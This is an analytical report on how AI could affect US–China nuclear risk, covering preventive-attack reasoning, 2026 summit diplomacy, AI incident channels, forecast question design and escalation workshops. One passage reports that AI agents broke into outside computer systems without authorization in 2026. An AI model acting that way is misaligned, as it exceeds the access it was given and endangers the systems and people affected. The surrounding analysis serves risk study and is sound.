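p × s × L > r × W

Suppose some leaders consider domination as bad as nuclear war, so that L and W cancel out. If p is 20%, s is 25% and r is 10%, the left side is 5%, which is less than r, and the attack looks foolish. If new AI results lead these leaders to raise p to 50%, the left side becomes 12.5% and the attack looks worthwhile. No cabinet would calculate like this, but the example shows how a change of opinion about AI could make war more attractive without any new dispute between the two countries.

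There are good replies to each step of this argument. An attack would probably only delay the rival, because engineers would survive and copies of the AI could be stored anywhere. Nobody knows in advance how large a lead is decisive. Perry World House argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so a country that is behind in AI has time to respond before its rival turns its lead into weapons. It also has less drastic options than an attack, such as stealing the technology or catching up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

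The history of preventive attacks on nuclear programs is mixed. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, but China is the closer comparison. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969. Neither government went ahead, although China was far less able to retaliate then than it is now.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If each country expects the others to disable any AI project that comes close to dominance, none has much reason to rush toward it. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. This kind of deterrence requires each side to see how far the other has progressed and to agree roughly on what is too far. Neither is true at present, and the companies involved have strong reasons to keep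 their best work secret.

Sabotage is much more likely than bombing, and it links this scenario to the one in which an AI cyber operation reaches nuclear command. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems without authorization. None of the known cases involved nuclear networks, but governments have to take seriously the possibility of a cyberattack that nobody ordered.

By late 2026, several prominent forecasters had also brought forward the dates at which they expected AI to surpass human experts, some of them to within about two years. These earlier dates put the tense period inside the window of a five-year forecast. In another invented example, if rivals fear that one of them is about to gain a decisive lead, there is a 2% chance that one uses force against the other's AI projects, and a 10% chance that such an attack ends in nuclear use. If the chance that this fear arises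 by the end of 2031 is 20%, this path adds 0.04 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war; if the chance is 70%, it adds 0.14 points. The second figure is more than three times the first but still small beside Hu and colleagues' overall estimate of 1.3% by 2030.

Short timelines may affect the forecasting method more than they affect this one path. A forecaster who applies the same annual rate to each of five years assumes that 2031 will be much like 2026. If timelines are short, that assumption is poor, and past crises become a weaker guide to future ones.

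### Flashpoints and summits

Most of the scenarios start near Taiwan, and the dispute there has not eased. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Xi said the United States must "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Japan could also be drawn in. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that it could deploy its military if a Chinese move on Taiwan also threatened Japanese territory. Japanese forces would give Washington and Beijing more actions to misread, much as Taiwan's cruise missiles do in "Artificial Escalation".

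Contact between the two governments has still increased. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and at Shenzhen they and Putin declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The Shanghai meeting may have done more for safety than the declaration, because these rules address the kind of collision that starts Johnson's flash war.

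The main diplomatic achievement on AI is still Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It rules out a machine that launches weapons by itself, which neither government seems to want anyway, but it doesn't cover a machine that gives false warnings or bad advice to the humans in control.

In September 2026, two scholars proposed going further. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI never be allowed to decide alone to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command. Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use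 the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

The governments did take a smaller step that month, holding a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, they agreed to continue it, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' accounts of the visit largely match on these points, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms, though Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Beijing's account adds that AI must stay under human control. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while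 Trump opposes global regulation.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation, a gap that Jiang's definition would fill. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

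It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place on time. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th of the month, apparently November, but neither appears to have announced since then that it happened. Even if the officials never met, the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November.

### Confidence-building measures and hotlines

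Lonergan points out that the new dialogue and channel have no means of enforcement or verification, and suggests judging them as confidence-building measures instead of arms control. IST's 2023 study listed four kinds of confidence-building measures, and by the end of 2026 the two countries had at least started on each.

Governments can promise to keep AI out of certain weapons or decisions, as in the 2024 statement, but nobody can verify that they comply. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has, but not whether a launch computer runs a neural network. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS notes that a government has little reason to restrict itself if it doesn't believe its competitor will do the same. An unverified promise can still help a little, because officials who oppose a risky system can cite it in arguments within their own government.

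Shared safety standards would cover how each side tests its systems. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Perry World House argues that such standards are easier to agree on than limits on secret weapons, since commercial developers already publish many of their methods. A useful standard for nuclear warning might require any AI to complete a silent trial of several years before it may raise an alarm. But each side may hesitate to give advice that makes the other's weapons more reliable.

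IST also proposed training policymakers. A leader who understands why most alarms from a very accurate system can still be false is less likely to act on one. The training requires no trust between the two countries, because each can train its own leaders. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, which produced the September proposals, but presidents don't attend it.

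The last kind is better communication in a crisis. Cold War experience with this is somewhat encouraging. In 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Washington used its hotline to Moscow to explain that the American aircraft heading toward the area were going to help the ship, and the Soviets did not mistake them for an intervention.

The Chinese record is worse. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The balloon is only one case, and Beijing had little to gain from talking then, whereas it would gain a great deal from learning that an attack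 was a mistake. But junior officers would still need permission to speak during a nuclear alarm, and a missile arrives in half an hour.

The new AI incident channel has further gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The channel also grew out of trade talks led by Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Such a channel may be adequate for reporting a rogue program that shuts down a hospital. But if an AI agent got into a nuclear command network, the warning would have to reach the presidents and the military within minutes, and Treasury officials are an odd route for it.

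Advance notice of missile launches avoids much of this difficulty, because China's leaders can approve it before anything happens. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, and China signed a similar agreement with Russia in 2009. The same arrangement between the United States and China would cover tests like the one in July 2026 without requiring an officer to pick up a phone during a crisis.

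## Turning trends into forecast questions

People can keep disagreeing about whether the United States and China are making diplomatic progress on nuclear risk because nobody has to specify in advance what would count. In Metaculus' *Will diplomatic engagement between the U.S. and China on nuclear risk reduction* (2025), 100 forecasters gave a 35% chance that such engagement would increase in 2025. One reader might count a single phone call between presidents as an increase, while another would insist on formal talks. Unless the resolution criteria define an increase, forecasters have to predict how the judge will interpret the word as well as what the governments will do.

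### Drafting a question that someone can settle

A forecast question needs an event, a threshold that separates yes from no, a deadline and the sources used to determine the answer. One fear is that China will come to rely on AI to interpret warnings of attack. The invented drafts below turn that fear into a question about neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples.

| Draft | What people could still dispute |
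|---|---|
| Will China rely on AI in its nuclear warning system? | What counts as AI, how much use is reliance, and by when |
| By the end of 2030, will China's missile warning system include a neural network? | Whether a program that schedules radar repairs counts, or one still on trial |
| By the end of 2030, will China have put into service a neural network that labels satellite or radar detections as missile launches? | Who decides, since China is unlikely to announce it |
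| The same, as confirmed by the Chinese government or the Pentagon's yearly report on China's military by the end of 2035 | What happens if the Pentagon writes that China has "probably" done it |

The last draft of the question still needs rules for borderline cases. The question writer might accept an assessment that says "probably", because intelligence agencies seldom write anything firmer about secret systems. Research papers and contracts shouldn't count, since much military research never leads to a working system. A network that runs alongside the old equipment without issuing alerts might count only once it can raise an alarm.

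Each draft of the question is easier to resolve than the one before but less closely tied to the original fear, and forecasters answering the final draft are mostly predicting what the Pentagon will publish.

Even a carefully worded question can be hard to answer when the facts are unclear. In June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley in the Himalayas, and 20 Indian soldiers died. Two years later, Wehsener and colleagues asked forecasters about Chinese military action in contested territory. They defined this as Chinese troops entering another country or crossing a line of actual control, with at least five people killed in the fighting. The forecasters debated Galwan at length when they counted past cases for their base rate. The deaths easily passed the threshold, but public reports didn't establish exactly where the fight took place or whether Chinese troops had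 crossed the line.

With so few cases, counting or excluding one ambiguous clash changes the estimate a lot. Two clashes in 40 years would imply about a 23% chance of at least one more in the next five years, while three would imply about 32%.

### The questions of 2022

IST and Metaculus published nine forecasts on seven trends.

| Trend | Question | Main rules | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
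| AI in nuclear command | Will the country have a neural network in its NC3 by January 1, 2028? | It must be an essential part of a listed task, such as target selection, trajectory planning or anti-jamming, even if older systems check it. Wargaming doesn't count. Credible public reports must confirm it by January 1, 2038. | United States 20%, China 15% |
| Armed naval drones | When will the country field an unmanned naval vehicle with offensive weapons? | Remote control is enough. Tests and exercises don't count. Public reports must confirm it. | United States September 2025, China May 2026 |
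| Chinese AI research | What share of the world's high-impact AI papers will come from China in 2027? | Peer-reviewed papers with more than 1.5 times the average citations for their field, from OECD data | 30% |
| Chinese military action | Will China take military action in contested territory before 2028? | Chinese troops must cross a border or line of control, and at least five people must die, counting both sides. | 27% |
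| US–China clashes | Will the two militaries have an air or sea incident before 2028? | It must involve an aircraft or naval vessel and cause military casualties. Civilian casualties don't count. | 19% |
| No first use | Will China abandon the policy by 2028? | An official must revoke or clearly contradict it and not retract the statement within a week. A deliberate nuclear first strike also counts. | 5% |
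| Nuclear testing | Will China carry out a nuclear test by 2028? | The Arms Control Association's tally decides, unless Metaculus finds that it uses different criteria. Failed tests and harmless demonstrations count, but lethal attacks don't. | 8% |

The forecasters expected nuclear command systems to use neural networks first for limited tasks, such as removing noise from signals or planning missile trajectories, with older software running alongside as a check. They thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks because it had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems to work around.

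For armed naval drones, the forecasters expected the opposite order, with the United States first, because the Chinese military has usually lagged in developing and integrating technology. They saw no technical obstacle for either country. Since 2005, Israel had used a remote-controlled boat that can carry a gun, and Russia was reportedly developing an autonomous nuclear torpedo. Some forecasters suspected that both countries had already fielded armed naval drones in secret. The forecasters were very uncertain about the dates. They gave the United States a 25% chance of fielding the drones by May 2024 and a 75% chance of doing so before November 2027. They saw a 29% chance that China would field them only after January 2028.

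China produced about 24% of high-impact AI papers in 2021. The forecasters expected growth, but several thought a shrinking supply of young researchers and competition from the United States, India and the European Union would limit it.

Several forecasters thought China would eventually try to take territory from Taiwan, but were unsure about the next five years. An invasion would be hard to supply, China's navy still needed to grow, and the country depended on exports to the West. The small Kinmen Islands, which Taiwan governs, looked more exposed. Some forecasters thought Russia's poor results in Ukraine might make Beijing more cautious, while others thought Beijing might be as overconfident as Moscow had been.

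Growing American and Chinese activity in the South China Sea raised the estimate for an air or sea incident. The forecasters also saw reasons for a lower estimate. Tension might make both sides more careful, better long-distance tracking might let them keep further apart, and drones were replacing crewed aircraft. Shooting down a drone causes no casualties, so it wouldn't count as an incident.

That rule makes the question easier to settle, but it excludes the kind of event that starts two of the worst-case stories. "Artificial Escalation" and Johnson's flash war both begin when Taiwan destroys an unmanned Chinese craft. Only a later clash between American and Chinese forces that caused military casualties would count, and by then the crisis might already be out of control.

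The forecasters thought China might renounce its no-first-use policy to frighten countries that planned to help Taiwan. But needing to threaten a first strike could make China's conventional forces look weak, which gives Beijing a reason to keep the policy. The forecasters raised their estimate for nuclear testing because of recent activity at China's Lop Nur test site, but kept it low because computers can simulate explosions and countries that have signed the test ban treaty have generally respected it.

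### When the answer may stay secret

For the question on nuclear command to end in a yes, a military has to adopt a neural network and the public has to find out within the following ten years:

P(adopted and revealed) = P(adopted) × P(revealed|adopted)

Wehsener and colleagues give one forecaster's figures.

| | Chance of adoption | Chance the public finds out, if adopted | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
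| United States | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| China | 70% | 15% | 10.5% |

This forecaster thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks, but gave the question about China half the chance of resolving yes. The group as a whole also expected China to lead in adoption, yet its published medians were 20% for the United States and 15% for China. Anyone who reads these medians as forecasts of adoption will rank the two countries in the wrong order and probably underestimate both. The medians also can't be converted back into chances of adoption, because a 15% forecast could come from a 75% chance of adoption and a 20% chance of disclosure, or the other way around.

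If 2038 comes and nobody has reported a neural network in either country's NC3, Metaculus will settle both questions as no. But silence is weak evidence about a secretive government. By this forecaster's numbers, the chance that China had adopted one anyway would be

P(adopted|no report) = 0.70 × 0.85 / (1 − 0.105)

or about 66%, barely below the original 70%. For the United States, the chance would fall from 60% to 49%. A forecaster who was completely wrong about Chinese adoption could still earn an excellent score, because the score depends only on what becomes public.

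Metaculus could have published separate probabilities for adoption and disclosure. Nobody could score the adoption estimate while the truth stayed secret, but policymakers would see how likely the forecasters thought adoption was. The nuclear test question has the same defect. The forecasters generally thought a Chinese test was more likely than their 8% forecast implies, but doubted that the public would learn of one.

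Questions about public documents avoid this difficulty. In Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm* (2021), 41 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the US government would affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Metaculus resolved the question as yes in October 2022, less than a year after the question opened. But such a question measures only whether a government makes a promise.

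### How well the proxies work

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something that isn't. IST included armed naval drones because it thought they might signal greater openness to AI and could also raise tension between the two countries. It included research papers as a measure of investment in AI, noting that some Chinese universities work closely with the military.

Drone boats are a poor proxy for AI in nuclear command. A remote-controlled boat needs no AI at all, and a navy can buy one without changing anything in its nuclear forces. The forecast itself also limits how much anyone could learn from a yes. Nuclear war and drone boats together can't be more likely than nuclear war alone, so for any outcome U and event C:

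P(U|C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

Forecasters learn little when a trend they already expected to continue does so. They gave the United States a 75% chance of fielding an armed naval drone before November 2027. Even if nuclear war were impossible without such drones, their arrival by then could raise its probability by at most a third, for example from 1.5% to 2%.

Paper counts are public, but they depend on the settings used. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will a Chinese institution have the most "high impact" AI* (2022) is a good model because it tells forecasters exactly which options to select on the OECD's website, including the citation threshold and the types of publication and institution. It covers all types of publication, while IST's question covers only peer-reviewed ones, so the two could give different results from the same database.

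In Metaculus' *What will the share of high impact AI publications from China be* (2023), a public version of IST's question, 11 forecasters gave a median of 46.6% for 2027. The middle half of their distribution ran from 37.4% to 54.9%, well above the Pro Forecasters' 30%. The gap makes it hard to treat either forecast as settled. The public forecasters may have had newer data or read the definition differently.

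A policymaker would learn little about nuclear risk from even a perfect forecast of the share. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the ratio of China-authored to U.S.-authored highly cited (top 1%)* warns that citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, and the quality of a country's papers is a much weaker indicator of its missile warning systems. If Beijing moved its best researchers to secret weapons projects, they would publish less, and China's share would fall even as its weapons work expanded.

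China's no-first-use policy looks like a better proxy because it is about nuclear weapons, but China could break it without first renouncing it. In Metaculus' *If China detonates a nuclear weapon offensively as a first use*, 25 forecasters gave a median chance of 37% that China would have officially renounced the policy before such a strike. By that estimate, a first strike would probably come without an announcement to warn of it.

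The estimate later rose to 75%. Metaculus' *If the U.S. detonates a nuclear weapon offensively as a first use* (2024) has the same figure for the chance that China would have renounced its policy before an American first strike. These numbers deserve little weight because both questions depend on a nuclear attack that will probably never happen. The forecasters will therefore probably never be scored, so they have little reason to spend much time on the questions.

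### What the 2022 set leaves out

The set has no question on nuclear war itself. The closest is the one on no first use, since a deliberate Chinese first strike would count as abandoning the policy. But a launch on a false alarm doesn't count as deliberate if there is strong evidence that it was a mistake, so the false-warning war over Taiwan could happen without the question resolving yes.

The questions also omit two conditions of that scenario. The listed tasks for neural networks in NC3 don't include judging whether an attack is under way, although removing noise from a radar signal comes close. No question covers launch on warning, which China could adopt without giving up its declared policy.

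It also has no conditional questions, so readers can't tell how much more worried they should be if one of the trends continues. A useful pair would cover the chance of nuclear use by 2035 if China puts a neural network into its NC3 and if it doesn't.

Metaculus users have since written pairs of this kind. In will_aldred's *US-China war before 2035?*, six forecasters gave a 10% chance of war if the United States has a new sea-launched cruise missile by 2030, and 4% if it doesn't. This is more useful to a planner than separate forecasts of the missile and the war, but six forecasters is very few, and the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the missile itself makes war more likely.

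Conditional questions also have a practical drawback. The missile will either be there or not, so only one question in each pair can count, and the platform has to annul the other.

### Choosing questions by how much they would teach

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to find informative questions systematically. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, for about an hour each, about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

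Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, added detail and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They usually repeated this for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, to build a chain of increasingly worrying signs. FRI offered $1,000 to people whose interviews led to the most valuable questions. The interviewers noticed that people still tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more probable ones.

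A separate team wrote the final questions so the experts didn't have to. The team looked for cases where a draft would resolve yes without the event the expert had in mind, or resolve no even though the event had happened. It also moved thresholds when a question's answer was too certain.

One expert suggested "Countries incorporating AI decision-making into their nuclear launch process." The finished question is a yes if any of three things happens by 2030:

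- an official of a nuclear power states that the country has put AI into its nuclear weapons control system or launch procedures, or plans to
- a nuclear power has an accident with its control system or a launch from its arsenal, and a current or former official blames the government's own AI
- AI becomes a main worry among nuclear risk experts (for example, half of their relevant speeches or newsletters mention it), and US government spending on AI reaches 0.1% of GDP

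This question is much easier to settle than IST's question on neural networks, because a single statement is enough. But it is further from what the expert said. Gen. Cotton's remarks about adopting AI in nuclear systems arguably meet the first condition already, and the third could be met without any AI in any country's nuclear forces. The superforecasters put the probability of a yes at 18%.

FRI ranked questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate of the outcome. A high value requires an event that would make a real difference and has a reasonable chance of happening. The formula averages the change over both possible answers:

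VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here D measures the distance between the new probability q and the old probability p. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If the answer wouldn't change the estimate, q equals p and D is zero. FRI then divides the result by the most anyone could learn, which is the value of being told directly whether the outcome will happen:

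H = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Take the earlier invented example, with a 20% chance that both countries rely on AI to judge whether an attack is under way. The risk of nuclear use is 3% if they do, 1% if they don't, and 1.4% overall. D is then 0.0070 for a yes and 0.00064 for a no, so the value of information is

0.2 × 0.0070 + 0.8 × 0.00064 = 0.0019

H is 0.074, so the answer would remove about 2.6% of the uncertainty about nuclear use. The reduction is small even though the trend triples the risk, because after a yes, nuclear use would still be very unlikely and nobody would know whether it will happen.

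Now suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI false alarm makes one country order a launch and cancel it just in time, and that the risk of nuclear use would then be 20%. If the overall risk is still 1.4%, asking whether this will happen removes about 5% of the uncertainty, twice as much as the first question. Almost all of that value comes from the unlikely case in which the event happens, so a planner who needs to learn something by next year may reasonably prefer the first question.

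For many pairs of questions that sound related, learning the answer to one reveals very little about the other. In *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan?* (will_aldred, 2024), 17 forecasters gave a 60% chance that China would have 1,000 nuclear weapons by 2030 if the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, and 58% if it didn't. Other forecasters gave a 3% chance that the United States would make such a threat. Given these figures, learning whether it did would remove less than 0.01% of the uncertainty about whether China would have 1,000 weapons by 2030.

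### How strong the evidence for conditional trees is

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and FRI then chose a smaller set for closer study, at about 20 minutes a question. For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues took popular AI questions from two platforms, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. If the two groups were equally informative, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among later questions, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

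These averages come from seven or eight people, and one of them strongly affected the results. The highest-scoring question for 2030 was about AI systems locking many people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel or jobs. It removed 3.6% of the uncertainty on average. One superforecaster gave this event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gave the question a score of 25%. The other seven people's scores averaged about 0.5%. Using their average for this question would cut the overall advantage by roughly a third.

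The comparison also favored the interviews. FRI chose most of its interview questions because they had scored well in the first round, and the same eight superforecasters judged them again in the second. It chose the platform questions because many people had answered them, which often means they were fun or important in their own right. Some advantage is still very likely real, since only the interview questions were written to be informative. The study can't show how much of that advantage comes from the interviews and how much from discarding the weaker questions.

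The value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong. FRI could check by surveying the same people again after 2030. Some respondents also struggled with conditional forecasts and at first gave answers implying that extinction and an earlier event together were more likely than extinction alone.

IST couldn't simply borrow FRI's best questions, because a question that is uninformative about extinction may be informative about nuclear war. For example, FRI asked about an AI arms race, which could resolve yes if the American and Chinese governments both spend heavily on AI while their researchers collaborate much less and their economies remain similar in size, among other ways. Superforecasters put the chance of a yes at 39%, but on average an arms race would hardly have changed their estimate of extinction. It might have changed their estimate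 of a war over Taiwan much more. Repeating the whole process for US–China nuclear use would be expensive, though FRI thinks shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions would usually be more efficient.

### The Taiwan and AI 2027 series

Metaculus has two later sets of questions on the same trends. *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024) covers tension between the United States and China, nuclear risk and the supply of advanced AI chips. Its advisers included nuclear specialists such as James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and AI governance experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The other series tests *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research in 2027 and sets off an arms race between the two countries. According to Metaculus, the Taiwan series has 51 questions and the AI 2027 series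 16.

The Taiwan series fills the largest gap in the 2022 set by including a question on nuclear conflict itself. That question, by will_aldred in *Will there be nuclear conflict*, covers conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan. Eight forecasters first gave it a 2% chance by 2030 and a 4% chance by 2035. Later, with 28 forecasters, the estimates were 1% and 1.5%.

The series also includes questions about steps on the way to nuclear use. Forecasters gave a 20% chance that, before 2030, China would officially threaten to use nuclear weapons if others interfered over Taiwan. *US-China war before 2035* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) covers conventional war and also appears in an older Metaculus series on nuclear risk. On related questions, forecasters put the chance of war at 2.5% before 2027 and 15% before 2050. Readers can use these questions to compare the risks of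 a threat, a war and a nuclear war, although different people answered each one and the definitions don't quite match.

The AI 2027 series follows a published scenario. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced questions on milestones in AI abilities, the race between countries and government oversight, with advice from the scenario's authors. Readers can check each question against the scenario, which they can't do with IST's unpublished scenarios. If the early milestones arrive on time, the later parts of the scenario deserve more attention.

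But the milestones test the scenario's timing better than its ending. AI could automate research in 2027, as described, without making nuclear war more likely, or it could do so three years late and still frighten one government into attacking the other. A study of nuclear escalation would best use these questions as the conditions in new pairs, each with an outcome from the Taiwan series.

In a third series, a question by will_aldred (2024) connects AI to nuclear risk more directly. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that, five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), AI would have undermined nuclear deterrence. Such a question is much harder to settle than one about a war, because in a year without a nuclear attack, a judge would have to decide whether deterrence had worked or nobody had wanted to attack.

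## Estimating the chance of escalation step by step

Forecasters have almost no base rate for nuclear use, so they have to rely on judgment. In the Carnegie Endowment study of April 2025, Jamie Kwong, Anna Bartoux and James Acton tried to make that judgment easier by having people estimate the chance of each step toward nuclear war separately.

They held three one-day workshops in 2024, on North Korea in Washington, on Russia in London and on China at Stanford. Each brought together 12 to 14 skilled forecasters, nuclear policy experts, country specialists and a few psychologists and scientists. In all, 36 people took part, two of them more than once. Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029. The Carnegie Endowment researchers wrote these four for China:

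- The United States announces that it will build a storage site for nuclear warheads in Japan, and China responds with a nuclear test. During an allied air exercise, a Chinese missile brings down a Japanese airliner, and a Chinese and an Australian fighter collide.
- Taiwan buys an American missile defense system. China fears that the system's radar will also help defend the United States itself. After a cyberattack and accusations of sabotage on both sides, China destroys the radar with cruise missiles.
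- Xi Jinping dies suddenly and a general hints that the army should take charge. Chinese drones fly over Taiwan, and an unidentified submarine apparently torpedoes a Japanese coast guard ship.
- Japan decides to build an outpost on the disputed Senkaku Islands. A Japanese destroyer fires on a Chinese one that enters the surrounding waters, and a Chinese jet fires back.

The participants also received assumptions about each side's forces, including that by 2029 China has more than 900 operational warheads and credible options for launching on warning. The assumptions don't mention AI in either country's command system, and the only use of AI in the four crises is to fake a photograph of the general's arrest. The results are therefore about escalation in general, and anyone applying them to AI has to work out which steps AI would change.

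### Six thresholds

The researchers divided escalation into six thresholds, starting with the crisis itself.

| Threshold | What has happened (China workshop) |
|---|---|
| 0 | The starting crisis, with 25 dead |
| 1 | Another 100 people have died |
| 2 | China has put its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | China has used a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States has used a nuclear weapon |
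| 5 | China has used a nuclear weapon against a US state |

Nuclear use here means any nuclear explosion outside a country's own territory, even a test over empty ocean. Participants generally thought a crisis was most likely to cross the nuclear threshold through a test or demonstration, so their estimates of nuclear use include explosions that kill nobody.

p(m,n) is the probability that a crisis at threshold m escalates next to threshold n. Everyone had to estimate the five single steps, from p(0,1) to p(4,5). They could also estimate any of ten jumps that skip one or more thresholds. For example, p(0,2) is the probability that China alerts its nuclear forces before another 100 people have died. Each estimate covered the whole crisis, with no deadline for the escalation.

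If a crisis can only go up one step at a time, the chance that it ends in an attack on a US state is

p(0,1) × p(1,2) × p(2,3) × p(3,4) × p(4,5)

If each of the five steps has a 10% chance, the chance of all-out war, which the researchers call threshold 5, is 1 in 100,000. If each has a 1% chance, it is 1 in 10 billion. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten at every step will therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 on the chance of all-out war.

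Jumps can change the total a great deal. Suppose someone gives 10% to each single step and also 10% to p(0,2). There are now two routes to all-out war, and the total is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the original figure. A jump straight from the crisis to an attack on a US state, p(0,5), would add just as much with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, because nothing else has to happen first.

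The false-warning war over Taiwan would involve such a jump. China's forces are on alert, a computer falsely reports incoming missiles, and China fires at the United States without any earlier nuclear use. On the Carnegie ladder this is p(2,5), and a participant who left it blank in effect gave it a probability of zero. The researchers made the jumps optional because 15 estimates per crisis seemed too many, and they concede that this may have biased participants toward step-by-step escalation. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about AI, because a false alarm is dangerous mainly in that it lets a crisis skip steps.

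### How far the participants disagreed

For one of the China crises, the highest estimate of the chance of all-out war was about 9%, and the lowest was twenty orders of magnitude smaller. If that crisis happened once a second, the highest estimate implies that all-out war would take 11 seconds to occur on average, while the lowest implies that it would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

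An estimate of 1 in a quadrillion can't be meant literally, and the Carnegie Endowment researchers treat it and 1 in 10 billion as two ways of dismissing the possibility. But they think the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion is real, because it could arise when one person gives each step a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, and good forecasters can usually distinguish 10% events from 1% events. The estimates differed so much that the study couldn't establish whether crises with China, Russia or North Korea were the most dangerous.

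Forecasters with excellent records disagree almost as much. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

The Carnegie participants also disagreed about how an all-out war would come about. Sixteen routes lead from threshold 0 to threshold 5. On average, each participant put 70% to 75% of their probability of all-out war on a single route, but in every crisis between five and eight different routes were someone's favorite. In one North Korean crisis, one participant was almost certain that such a war would begin with a direct jump to an attack on a US state, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold in order.

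This confidence puzzled the researchers, because most participants had stressed in discussion how hard it is to predict escalation. Multiplying the chances of each step may explain some of it, since someone can be quite unsure about the next step and still appear sure about the route. In the example with two routes, the person thinks the crisis is equally likely to go next to an alert or to another 100 deaths. But the route that skips the deaths has one step fewer, so it accounts for 91% of the chance of all-out war.

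Experts in one field were no more pessimistic than experts in another, but they disagreed about how quickly a conflict would escalate. Nuclear specialists expected it to happen quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their estimates. Forecasters mostly expected slower escalation and said a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates.

In the China workshop, participants thought a conflict that threatened the regime, such as a losing war over Taiwan, would be especially dangerous. They worried less about the succession crisis because they expected the United States and its allies to be careful while China was in turmoil. Some argued that China would have the stronger conventional forces in the region by 2029 and so would probably not need nuclear weapons. The group generally assumed that China's leaders would avoid big risks.

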